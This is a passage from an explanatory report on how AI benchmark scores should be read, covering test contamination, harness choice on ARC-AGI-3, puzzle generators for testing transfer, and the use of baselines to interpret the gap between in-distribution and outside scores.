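To limit repeated selection, ARC Prize tells companies not to use its evaluations as a development tool. It also generally restricts official tests of commercial models to companies with revenue above $10 million a month, reasoning that a company with many customers has to make its models useful for more than one benchmark.

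A developer can still train a model on the public tasks or on thousands of new ones written to resemble them. For a model trained that way, the private tasks are new items of a familiar type, much like the puzzles a generator produces from a new seed.

The annual ARC Prize competition illustrates the difference between keeping a test secret and showing that its scores transfer. ARC Prize reported that the winning program in 2025 scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2's private set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next year's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent. The tasks were hidden and the winning programs can run offline, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation. But the entrants knew the type of puzzle and could practice on the public tasks. The score is therefore good evidence of skill at new ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but weaker evidence of other kinds of reasoning.

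### How the test setup changes the score

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and 70.3 percent with another. The score depends on how many levels the model finishes and how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time, so it is not the percentage of games solved. A score of 100 percent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

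The model needs software, called a *harness*, to pass it each state of the game and carry out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two. With the standard harness, every model has the same simple interface and keeps only the notes it writes. With the adapted harness, the model can use its developer's memory features, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

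| Model | Standard harness (%) | Adapted harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |

ARC Prize also varied how much GPT-6 Astra reasoned before each move. Its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the standard harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 percent with the adapted one. The model could evidently work out the rules of nearly every game, so its main difficulty with the standard harness was probably keeping track of what it had learned.

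The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard harness, at about 80 percent. But the best score ARC Prize lists for it is 97.72 percent, below GPT-6.2 Astra's 100 percent.

OpenAI and ARC Prize argued about the test setup in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to missing memory features. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model, and ARC Prize replied that a common setup keeps comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize had decided to report results from both the standard harness and an adapted one. The standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapted one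 is closer to how customers can use the models.

A harness can also be designed for a particular benchmark. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against earlier moves and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99 percent on the public games in July, without further training. The team ran Opus first, reran its weaker games with Fable and kept the better result for each. Because the people who build a harness can learn about the benchmark, as they did here, a score can overstate how well a model copes with unfamiliar tasks even if its training included nothing similar.

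### Private, dated and refreshed problems

Researchers can protect a fixed benchmark from contamination in several ways, and can add a second benchmark to check whether gains extend beyond it.

| Remedy | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | Developers cannot easily train on the test items | Outsiders cannot check the problems for errors |
| Problems written after a model's training | The model cannot have seen them, and they can be public | They protect only against contamination of older models |
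| Regularly refreshed problems | Leaked items soon go out of use | New editions may be harder or easier |
| A control benchmark | It can show whether a gain reaches related problems | It must be related and leave room for improvement |

Problems released after a model was trained work well as a check on memorization, as Wu and colleagues' comparison of the 2024 and 2025 AIME showed. But the 2025 problems will not offer the same protection against memorization by a model trained in 2026. The AIME also adds only 30 questions a year, so collecting 1,000 would take about 33 years, and a score on any one year's set is very noisy. Even new AIME questions are of a familiar type to a model trained on decades of earlier papers.

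AI models can now write replacement problems much faster. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes multiple-choice questions from textbooks. One model works out a chain of solution steps and writes a question to match, and another model checks both. Experts who solved a random sample found errors in 3 percent of the machine learning answers and none of the finance answers. The paper cites error rates of 5 percent for GSM8K and 6.5 percent for MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge.

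The experts spent about 24 minutes on each question, so careful checking still takes a lot of their time. The system also relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which the team then tested on the finished questions. These models might do better than others on questions they had written or approved, or the checks might have removed the questions they could not answer.

Refreshing a benchmark makes scores from different years harder to compare. If a model scores 60 percent on one edition and a later model scores 65 percent on the next, the second edition may be easier. Researchers can estimate the difference in difficulty by testing the same older models on both editions, provided that neither edition was in their training data.

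Control benchmarks test transfer more directly because they can reveal shallow generalization, but Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments showed that suitable ones are hard to find.

### What a fixed set does better

Comparisons are more precise when every model answers the same problems. Suppose one model solves 65 percent of 1,000 problems and another solves 70 percent. If each had its own random set, the 5-point difference would have a standard error of

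√((0.65 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.30)/1000) ≈ 2.1 points

Now suppose that both models answer the same 1,000 problems. The stronger model alone solves 10 percent of them, the weaker model alone solves 5 percent, and the two models have the same result on the rest. The standard error is then

√((0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05²)/1000) ≈ 1.2 points

When two models take the same test, only the problems on which their results differ add noise to the comparison. If each model took a separate set, each would need about three times as many problems for the same precision. Researchers can also give models the same generated puzzles by reusing a generation seed, but those puzzles then form a fixed set too, and can leak if anyone publishes them.

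People also write more varied problems than templates produce. A thousand questions like those in GSM8K, whose writers avoided shared templates, therefore give more independent evidence about arithmetic reasoning than a thousand puzzles from a few templates.

Researchers can also use an unchanged test to compare models released years apart without rerunning the old ones. On ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set, the best commercial model scored 37.6 percent in December 2025, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 percent in November 2026. With a generator, researchers could make this comparison only if they kept the same code and settings. Even on a fixed set, though, scores can rise partly because of leaks and training on similar puzzles.

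## How can a generator be used to test transfer?

Researchers can test transfer by training a model on problems from some of a generator's settings and testing it on problems from others. Generated tests usually keep the training settings and change only the random seed, so a good score is weak evidence of how well the model would perform with different rules, wording or problem sizes.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traced this limit to how programmers build generators. They surveyed 55 environments (games and simulations) for testing reinforcement learning agents. In some, the researcher chooses only a seed, and the program makes every other choice without showing it to the researcher. In others, which they call *controllable*, the researcher can set features such as the number of objects or the strength of gravity.

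One useful experiment with a seed-only generator is to vary how many instances the agent trains on. The CoinRun study did this, but it could not isolate which features of a level caused trouble, because a new seed changes many features at once. Kirk and colleagues recommend that the researcher set the features under study and let the program choose the rest at random.

### Inside and outside the training range

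A generator with exposed settings allows three kinds of test. *Interpolation* uses settings from within the training range. *Combinatorial interpolation* uses values that each appeared in training, but never together. *Extrapolation* uses values that never appeared in training.

Kirk and colleagues describe a simulated world in which friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Similarly, logic-grid training puzzles could have either three houses and two to five attributes, or two to five houses and three attributes.

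| Test | Simulated world | Logic grid puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Friction 0.5, gravity 1 | Three houses, four attributes |
| Combinatorial interpolation | Friction 0.5, gravity 0.5 | Five houses, five attributes |
| Extrapolation | Friction 1.1, gravity 1.5 | Six houses, six attributes |

The survey's formal definition of combinatorial interpolation is narrower than its example suggests. The definition requires the test setting to lie in the convex hull of the training settings, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. In the example, that shape is a triangle, and the point where friction and gravity are both 0.5 lies outside it.

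A new combination can also be harder for reasons unrelated to its novelty. The five-by-five puzzle has about 2.5 × 10^10 possible arrangements, while the largest training puzzles have 1.7 million. A cleaner test would keep the size the same and recombine the clues. In training, "directly left of" might always link a name to a drink, and "next to" might always link a name to a pet. The test would then use "directly left of" to link names to pets and "next to" to link names to drinks.

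Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation between ordered values, such as numbers of houses, to be easiest, and unseen categories, such as a new type of clue, to be hardest. They see no reason to expect an agent with standard training to respond correctly to entirely unseen values. Language models have an advantage over such agents, because a model that has never trained on one generator's six-house puzzles may have read about other six-house puzzles during pretraining.

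### Seven things to hold out

The table lists features that researchers can hold out, from the most superficial to the most fundamental.

| Held out | Example for logic grid puzzles | What success would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation seed | New puzzles with the same settings | The model has not just memorized answers | Whether it can handle any other change |
| Wording | "Immediately to the left of" instead of "directly left of" | It does not depend on one sentence template | Whether it can handle different logic |
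| Names and values | Planets instead of pets | It does not depend on familiar words | Whether it can handle new sentences or logic |
| Size or depth | Six houses after training on up to five | Its method works on somewhat larger problems | How much further the method extends |
| Combinations of rules | Clue types that never occurred together | It can use the rules in new arrangements | Whether it can handle a rule it has not practised |
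| Rules | A new clue type | It can apply or work out an unpractised rule | Whether it can handle other families of puzzle |
| The whole generator | Another team's logic puzzles | Its skill does not depend on one program's habits | Whether it can handle other kinds of reasoning |

Lower rows are not always harder. Flamant and colleagues' system did badly on ZebraLogic mainly because the clues were unfamiliar, although the two tests covered the same puzzle sizes.

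### Changing the words without changing the logic

Some generators let researchers change presentation separately from difficulty. Reasoning Gym (Stojanovski et al.) has settings for variable names, number formats and problem framing. Researchers can train a model on one style and test it on another while keeping everything else the same.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, separated wording from logic in a different way. Their generator, ScaleLogic, writes puzzles that list facts and rules about people, and the model must choose the statement that follows from them, usually out of four. The people's properties are meaningless five-letter words, as in "If Alice is abcde, Alice is bcdef." The generator draws new words for every puzzle, so the model can't rely on knowledge of the world.

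The program works backwards from each statement. It adds the premises needed to prove the statement, then the premises needed to prove those, until the proof reaches the chosen depth. It then breaks every proof but one by removing a fact or rule or reversing part of it. Researchers can set the depth and the range of logical operators. The simplest puzzles use only "if–then" rules, and richer ones add "and", "not", "or" and "for all", in that order.

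Puzzles with more operators took longer to learn, but they also contained more complicated sentences. To check whether the wording caused the delay, Wang and colleagues rewrote simple rules in forms such as "If Alice is abcde and True, then Alice is bcdef or False", which add words but no reasoning. At depth 24, the model needed 20 training steps to reach 90 percent on the plain puzzles, 25 on the reworded ones, and 95 on puzzles with a genuine "and". The wording therefore explains little of the extra difficulty. Because the model trained on the reworded puzzles, this experiment measured learning rather than transfer. A transfer test would train the model on the plain rules and test it on the reworded ones.

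### Larger and deeper problems

Suppose researchers train a model on knights and knaves puzzles with three to seven people, then test it on puzzles with eight. Each person is either a knight or a knave, so each test puzzle has 2^8 = 256 possible arrangements, compared with at most 128 in training. A high score would show that the model's method extends a little beyond its training range, but not that it works for 20 people, where there are about a million arrangements.

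A low score would be harder to interpret, because larger problems are usually harder even for models that weren't specially trained on smaller ones. Stojanovski and colleagues tested finished models on easy and hard settings of Reasoning Gym. The table shows how many points the models' accuracy fell on the hard settings.

| Category | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 71.9 | 61.8 |
| Graphs | 33.8 | 29.6 |
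| Geometry | 33.1 | 11.8 |
| Algorithms | 25.6 | 27.9 |

The team suggests that the models may apply solution templates instead of robust strategies. But the models had not trained on the easy settings, so the drops in score mainly measure how much harder the other settings are. To test transfer from easy to hard, researchers would need to train a model on the easy settings and compare its scores on the hard ones before and after training. Training another model on the hard settings would show how much a model can learn from them directly.

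Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the first of these comparisons in *OMEGA*. They wrote 40 problem generators with several levels of difficulty and used them for exploratory, compositional and transformative tests. In the exploratory tests, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by RLVR on 1,000 problems from the two easiest levels, then tested it on new problems from those levels and on problems from level 3.

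On logic grid puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the training levels and 53 points at level 3, so most of the gain carried over. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the training levels but only 8 at level 3. This comparison is rough because the researchers define difficulty separately for each type of problem, so moving from level 2 to level 3 may be a bigger step in geometry.

Training at more levels did not always extend the range. On problems about greatest common divisors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised the level 3 score from 6 to 10 percent, an increase of about one standard error with 100 test problems. Training on levels 1 to 4 left the level 5 score unchanged at 3 percent.

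Wang and colleagues tested extrapolation over a wider range. They trained versions of Qwen3-4B on ScaleLogic proofs with all the operators, each up to a different maximum depth, and tested them on deeper proofs. Training on deeper proofs let a model solve deeper ones. But at about three times their training depth, even the models trained up to depths 12 and 14 fell to roughly the 25 percent expected from guessing.

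Accuracy would decline with depth even if the models reasoned equally well at each step. If a proof were a chain with the same risk of error at each step, a model that solved 80 percent of proofs at depth 14 would solve about 51 percent (0.8³) at depth 42. The proofs in this test have branches, so tripling the depth may more than triple the number of steps. The fall to chance therefore does not prove that the models had learned a method that works only on shallow problems.

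The limit on answer length can also affect scores. Deeper proofs need longer answers, so Wang and colleagues raised the limit from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens for this test. Under the original limit, a model with a sound method could have run out of tokens before finishing a proof.

At depth 28, one of the trained models still scored 40 percent. Among six larger models tested without this training, only Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored as high. But 40 percent is not much above chance. If the model guessed whenever it could not find the proof, it found the proof only about 20 percent of the time.

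Further training can extend the range, at a cost that depends on the logic. The number of training steps T needed to reach 90 percent accuracy on puzzles up to depth D followed the formula

T = a × D^γ

where a is a constant for each kind of logic. The exponent γ was 1.05 for "if–then" rules and 2.60 with all the operators. Doubling the depth therefore took about twice as many steps for the simplest puzzles and six times as many for the richest.

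### Combining skills

In the compositional tests, Sun and colleagues trained the model on 500 problems for each of two skills, then tested it on problems that require both. For example, they trained it to find roots of polynomials and greatest common divisors of whole numbers. One combined problem was to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. Training did not improve the model's score on this combination.

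Accuracy rose most on problems combining polygon rotation with pattern matching, from 5 to 20 percent. Each compositional test had only 20 to 50 problems, so this gain has a standard error of 6 to 10 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues conclude that models trained by reinforcement learning struggle to integrate skills they have learned separately. But in one pair of skills, polygon rotation and pattern matching, the model had not fully learned both. Training raised its score to about 80 percent on rotation and only 22 percent on pattern matching. If each combined problem required both skills, and success at one was independent of success at the other, the model would solve about 18 percent of them (0.80 × 0.22), close to the 20 percent it achieved. The better evidence for their conclusion comes from pairs in which the model did well on each skill separately but improved little on the combination.

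The transformative tests keep the type of problem but are meant to make the familiar method impractical. In training, the model counts the paths across a small grid with scattered blocked cells, where each move goes up or right. One test problem has a ten-by-ten grid with a wall that leaves a single gap. Every path must go through that gap, and the only choice is when to make the first move right, so there are ten paths.

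After training, accuracy on most of the transformative tests remained near zero. On the transformative test for matrix rank, it fell from 70 to 40 percent, although it rose by 56 points on familiar matrix rank problems. Sun and colleagues suggest that training can entrench a method that no longer works. However, not every test problem requires a new method. A model could solve the wall problem by adding up the paths to each cell in turn, so a correct answer would not prove that it had noticed the shortcut. A model could also fail because the grid is larger.

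In *ClassicLogic*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) looked at combinations of solving strategies in Sudoku and three similar puzzles. One Sudoku strategy is to spot two cells in a row that can only hold the same two digits, such as 2 and 8, and then eliminate those digits from the row's other cells.

Three neuro-symbolic models trained on easy and moderate puzzles each solved fewer than 25 percent of the hard puzzles, which require strategies in unfamiliar sequences. These models combine neural networks with logical methods and are not language models. Hard puzzles also have longer solutions, which may partly explain the low scores. A solver built from the listed strategies used an average of 24.7 of them on hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 12.8 on moderate ones.

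### Changing the rules

Shahid and Rothe also trained the models only on Sudoku and tested them on KenKen, Kakuro and Futoshiki. KenKen adds arithmetic targets for groups of cells, Kakuro requires runs of cells to add up to given totals, and Futoshiki places "greater than" signs between cells. The table shows the percentage of moves that broke a rule.

| Model | Sudoku | KenKen | Kakuro | Futoshiki |
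|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Neural Network | 5.8 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| SATNet | 6.8 | 17.8 | 25.0 | 9.5 |
| Neural Module Network | 15.7 | 31.8 | 45.5 | 17.1 |

The paper's text calls this poor transfer, while the table's caption calls it good transfer. The measure used makes it hard to tell which is right. KenKen and Futoshiki keep Sudoku's ban on repeating a number in a row or column, so a model that ignored Futoshiki's "greater than" signs could still make mostly legal moves. Counting only violations of the new rules would be more informative. Legal moves also don't necessarily lead to a solution.

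*MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tests models on new rules for arithmetic, where they have a strong tendency to apply the usual ones. It takes calculations from GSM8K and changes the rules in nine ways. One rule adds a constant to every answer, so 123 + 10 might equal 138. Another reverses the digits of each number before the calculation and the digits of the result afterwards, so 123 + 1 becomes 321 + 1 = 322, and the answer is 223. The ordinary answer is still correct by coincidence about 20 percent of the time.

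A model can receive the rule in words, worked examples that follow it, or both. The table gives accuracy in percent for each case.

| Model | Rule only | 512 examples only | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7 | 87.2 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.7 | 51.1 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4 | 47.2 | 76.9 |

When a model is told the rule, its score measures whether it can apply the rule, but when it sees only examples, its score also depends on whether it can work the rule out. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini were much better at applying a rule than at discovering one. For GPT-5, many examples were about as useful as a description of the rule.

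O'Brien and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to infer eight of the rules from examples and tested it on the ninth. Its accuracy rose by 31.3 points when the held-out rule was making the answer negative, rose by only 0.4 points when it was giving the remainder after division, and fell by 25.5 points when it was swapping two digits. They conclude that the model did not learn a general skill of inferring rules.

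But the model often failed even when it had practised the rule. After training on all nine rules, its accuracy on new digit-exchange problems fell by 21.4 points. The team made all the training problems from one generation seed, which determines details such as which digits to exchange. The model may have learned to exchange one particular pair and then been tested on a different one. Researchers would need to vary these details in training before they could infer much about new rules from a failure on a ninth rule.

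### Leaving the generator behind

Wang and colleagues also tested their ScaleLogic models on outside benchmarks. The table compares ways of training Qwen3-4B on puzzles with all the operators and a depth of up to eight. The last column shows the average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Training | New ScaleLogic puzzles (%) | ZebraLogic, multiple choice (%) | Eight benchmarks (%) |
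|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 64.7 | 49.4 |
| RLVR, rewards for correct answers | 90.3 | 75.1 | 55.7 |
| RLVR, rewards for format only | 37.4 | 62.5 | 49.4 |
| RLVR, random rewards | 32.2 | 61.5 | 48.1 |
| Imitation of worked proofs | 97.3 | 4.1 | 24.1 |

Imitation produced the best in-distribution score and by far the worst transfer scores. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to the model forgetting general reasoning skills. But the model scored only 9.2 percent on GPQA, well below chance, so part of the loss probably came from unusable answers.

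Rewarding format alone did not raise the average score, so the gains from RLVR do not come just from learning the answer format. Learning to reason for longer may have contributed. Wang and colleagues trained the model with its thinking mode off, and its average response grew from about 1,700 to 5,600 tokens.

Training on puzzles with richer logic led to larger gains. After about 100 training steps, the average on the eight benchmarks had risen by 2.3 points with "if–then" rules alone and by 6.3 points with all the operators. Richer puzzles usually need longer answers, so the same number of steps does not mean the same amount of computing. With all the operators and a depth of up to 14, the gain reached 10.7 points.

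The team also trained the model on 3-SAT puzzles from another generator, in which the solver makes each variable true or false to satisfy a list of conditions. Training on larger 3-SAT puzzles raised the outside average until it levelled off at about 54 percent, while training on deeper ScaleLogic proofs raised it to 60.1 percent. The team trained each model until it solved about 90 percent of new puzzles of the kind it was trained on, so the in-distribution scores could not have shown this difference.

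### Features nobody thought to vary

All these tests within a generator vary only what its designer thought to vary. ScaleLogic has settings for depth and operators, but in every puzzle exactly one statement follows, and there is only one way to prove it. A model could do well at every setting without being tested on problems with no valid answer or problems with more than one proof of the same conclusion. Each distracting rule also has at least one side that uses only words found nowhere else in the puzzle, so a model might learn to discard these rules.

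Holding out more of a generator's own features can't remove this limit. Flamant and colleagues could have held out several of their 19 original clue types and still not have found out how poorly their system would do on ZebraLogic.

Outside benchmarks cover some of what a generator's designer overlooks, because other people chose the problems. Generators written by other teams have the same advantage and can also supply new problems. Held-out generators written by the same team, such as those of Zeng and colleagues, are a weaker check. Even separate teams may imitate the same well-known puzzles, so a few independent generators can still omit the same kinds of problems.

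A low score on an outside test also reveals little about why a model failed, because the test differs from the training puzzles in many ways at once. Researchers can use a controllable generator to look for the cause, adding the unfamiliar layout, clue types or sizes to their own test puzzles one at a time to see which lowers the score. If they then add that feature to the training puzzles, they will need a different outside benchmark to test whether the improvement transfers.

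## How should the gap between the two scores be read?

Flamant and colleagues' best system solved 93.2 percent of GeneralZebra and 64.7 percent of ZebraLogic. The 28.5-point gap does not directly measure how much skill failed to carry over, because the two tests were not equally hard to begin with. Before any training, the same language model scored 22.3 points higher on ZebraLogic than on GeneralZebra.

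### What a gap can contain

| Source of the gap | Example from the logic puzzles | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | The untrained model solves more of ZebraLogic than of GeneralZebra | Narrows it if the outside test is easier, widens it if harder |
| Format | ZebraLogic always asks for the full grid | Usually widens it |
| Rules | The training puzzles lack some of ZebraLogic's clue types | Widens it |
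| Subject | A model trained on puzzles takes a mathematics test | Usually widens it |
| Leaked outside problems | The model saw ZebraLogic puzzles in its original training | Narrows it |
| Repeated training puzzles | The smallest grids recur by chance | Widens it |
| Noise | Training runs differ by several points on ZebraLogic | Either |

These effects can cancel out. A gap of zero could mean that the skill carried over completely, or that it carried over badly to an easier test.

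Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) faced a similar problem in image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they collected new photographs by the same procedure as the original ImageNet test, and models scored 11 to 14 points lower on them. They divided the drop into overfitting to the old test through repeated use, a real difference between the old and new photographs, and sampling error. With 10,000 new photographs, sampling error was at most about one point. They could not separate the other two parts for a single model.

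Recht and colleagues could compare many models from different years. If repeated use of the old test had inflated its scores, the newest models should have gained least on the new photographs. Instead, each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. They also recovered the original scores almost exactly by selecting only the easiest new photographs, and concluded that the new test was slightly harder.

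### Subtracting a baseline

Testing the untrained model on both tests gives a first estimate of how they differ in difficulty. The gap after training is then

gap after = gap before + (in-distribution gain − transfer gain)

On the logic puzzles, training and the solver together added 78.0 points on GeneralZebra but only 27.2 on ZebraLogic, a difference of 50.8 points. The final gap between the two scores is only 28.5 points because the GeneralZebra score started 22.3 points below the ZebraLogic score.

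The result depends on which baseline the researchers subtract. The table compares the best system with three versions of Qwen3-0.6B. The third has the same trainable interface and training as the joined system, but no second model or solver.

| Baseline | Baseline scores, GeneralZebra and ZebraLogic (%) | Gain on GeneralZebra | Gain on ZebraLogic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thinking | 15.2 and 37.5 | 78.0 | 27.2 | 50.8 |
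| Without thinking | 2.9 and 4.9 | 90.3 | 59.8 | 30.5 |
| Trained interface, no solver | 7.9 and 7.5 | 85.3 | 57.2 | 28.1 |

Whether a score counts as a gain or a loss can depend on the baseline. The system trained without ZebraLogic-style clues scored 10.3 percent on ZebraLogic, 27.2 points below the thinking model and 5.4 points above the non-thinking one.

### What each baseline controls for

The thinking baseline shows what the original model can do when it can reason at length. It is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to use the joined system or the model alone. The non-thinking baseline excludes long reasoning, so it is more useful for estimating what training and the solver add to a model that answers directly. But it is a poor guide to how difficult the tests are, because a model that solves almost nothing gets about the same score on all of them.

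The version without a solver controls for practice on the puzzles and for the number of trainable parameters. Its low scores show that practice alone did not produce the gains. The training can also do harm, since this version scores 30 points lower on ZebraLogic than the untouched model with thinking. Flamant and colleagues saw a smaller loss when they joined two models to a calculator. They tried 890 ways of connecting the models, and all scored below the original model's 49.6 percent on GSM8K. A score below the baseline can therefore mean that a new skill failed to transfer, that training disrupted an existing one, or both.

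Leaks can distort a baseline too. Copies of about half of ZebraLogic got into the training data for Olmo 3, and outsiders cannot check whether the same happened with Qwen3. If it did, part of the 22.3-point difference comes from Qwen3 having trained on ZebraLogic's puzzles, rather than from those puzzles being easier.

An untrained model may also do badly because it has had little practice at the type of task. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, therefore give every model some practice before comparing them. The model first trains by reinforcement learning on one problem with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers each benchmark question several times, and the training rewards the answer it gives most often, so this second stage needs no answer key.

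Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other teams had trained further. In published results, those versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original in mathematics. After every model had been trained on the task, the difference almost disappeared, although a version trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

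However, their practice stage is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. It may have taught the original model the same skills that the other versions had already learned, in which case those skills could include reasoning. Leaked problems are another possible explanation, since this model could recite more than half of MATH-500. When Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of MATH-500, their scores on that half and on the other half were very close. This makes it unlikely that the models just memorized answers during practice, but both halves could have leaked earlier.

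### Using other models to estimate difficulty

One baseline gives only a rough idea of how two tests compare, and researchers can do better by testing many models on both. Recht and colleagues found that scores on the old and new photographs lay close to a straight line:

new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

ResNet-152, an image model, scored 78.3 percent on the old test. The line predicts a score of 66.7 percent on the new test, and the model scored 67.0, so its 11-point drop was about what its old score predicted.

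*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) calls the difference between a model's actual and predicted scores its *effective robustness*. A model can have high effective robustness just because its score on the original test is low. The paper therefore also measures *relative robustness*, which is how much a method changes a model's score on the new test. This corresponds to a gain in transfer score over the baseline.

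The right choice of reference models depends on the question. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits separate lines to 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 trained on a different image collection. For logic puzzles, a line fitted to models that never trained on the generator's puzzles would show how the two tests differ in difficulty, while a line fitted to models that all trained on them would show whether one training method transfers better than the others. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) makes the second comparison for models that answer questions about a text, using fully fine-tuned models as the reference.

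Flamant and colleagues tested only one untrained model on GeneralZebra, so nobody can draw such a line for their puzzles. A rough substitute is to assume that ZebraLogic is easier by the same amount in log-odds for every untrained model. For the model they tested, the difference was 1.21 with thinking and 0.55 without. An untrained model that solved 93.2 percent of GeneralZebra would then solve 97.9 percent of ZebraLogic with thinking, or 95.9 percent without. The joined system's ZebraLogic score is 33 points below the first figure and 31 below the second.

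The two baselines now give nearly the same result, whereas their differences in gain were 50.8 and 30.5 points. Much of that disagreement came from the fact that a percentage point means different things at different levels of accuracy. The estimate still extrapolates a long way from one weak model, and testing a few stronger models on both sets would improve it more than a better formula would.

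### Crossing the training sets and the tests

Researchers can also control for differences in difficulty by training two models, each on a different kind of puzzle, and testing both models on both kinds. Flamant and colleagues' 20-pass systems come close to this design.

| Clues in training | GeneralZebra (%) | ZebraLogic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No ZebraLogic-style clues | 81.1 | 10.3 |
| Only ZebraLogic-style clues | 8.0 | 45.3 |

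Suppose each score is the sum of three things: how good the training set is in general, how easy the test is, and a bonus when the training matches the test. Each training set and each test appears once in a matching pair and once in a mismatched pair, so subtracting the mismatched scores from the matching ones leaves only the bonus:

(81.1 + 45.3 − 10.3 − 8.0) / 2 ≈ 54 points

Matching the training to the test therefore raised scores by about 54 points, regardless of which test is harder. Each score comes from one run, but even if all four varied between runs as much as the best system's ZebraLogic scores, the standard error of this estimate would be only 6.7 points.

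The same program generated both training sets, so this experiment tests transfer between two styles of clue, not between two independent generators. A stricter version would train one system on puzzles from Flamant and colleagues' generator and another on puzzles from ZebraLogic's generator, then test both systems on new puzzles from each generator.

### Control benchmarks and repeated runs

A crossed experiment shows how much a skill depends on its training puzzles, but not how far it extends beyond the two kinds of puzzle. To measure how far it extends, researchers need a control benchmark from the same field. For the joined system, the control could be logic grid puzzles from a publisher whose layout and clues nobody consulted when designing the training puzzles.

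A control training set is useful too. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on the texts in its training data that most resembled each benchmark without duplicating its problems. This hardly changed the model's score on the MuSR mysteries, while training on real duplicates raised it by about 20 points. On ZebraLogic, training on the similar texts lowered the score from 36.9 to 22.9 percent. Training on related material alone does not explain the MuSR gain, though the similar texts may also have differed from the duplicates in difficulty and quality.

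All these comparisons need several training runs, with every trained model evaluated on both tests. The untrained model also needs to be tested repeatedly. One team measured Qwen3-0.6B's ZebraLogic score in thinking mode as 37.5 percent and another measured it as 30.3 percent. Using the lower figure would raise the gain from 27.2 to 34.4 points.

### Four patterns of results

In the table, "high" and "low" describe gains over the baseline, not the scores themselves.

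| In-distribution gain | Transfer gain | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The skill carries over; the training puzzles imitate the outside test; the model has learned to give usable answers | An outside benchmark that played no part in designing the training |
| High | Low | The skill depends on the generator's wording or rules; the outside test leaves little room to improve; training damaged another skill | Generated puzzles with one unfamiliar feature added at a time |
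| Low | High | Training brought out an existing ability or leaked answers; the generated test is too easy or too hard to show a gain | Training with rewards for format alone, then a test on newly written problems |
| Low | Low | The puzzles were too hard or too easy to learn from; the marking program rejects correct answers | A check of the marking by hand, then training at another difficulty |

Flamant and colleagues' best system belongs in the top row. The team had already copied ZebraLogic's layout and clue types, so much of the system's transfer gain probably comes from imitating the test. An earlier version without those clue types showed the high–low pattern.

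Stojanovski and colleagues' model came close to the low–high pattern, odd as that pattern may look. Training on games helped the model much more with algebra than with the games.

Average scores do not show which skill a model lacks. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates each model's ability in 100 skills, using the answers of 3,811 models to 9,523 questions. A language model chose the skills that each question needs, and human annotators agreed with 83.6 percent of the choices they checked. Identifying the skills is easier for generated questions because the program can record which rules it used. Recording accuracy by clue type would have revealed ZebraLogic's unfamiliar clues much sooner than an overall score of 4.1 percent.

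### When does a score support a claim about reasoning?

Even a large gain on both tests does not establish that a model reasons better. How strongly the gain supports that claim depends on the tests' *construct validity*, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the ability in question. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers try to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as personality.

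A claim that a language model reasons well, based on its score, needs at least five premises:

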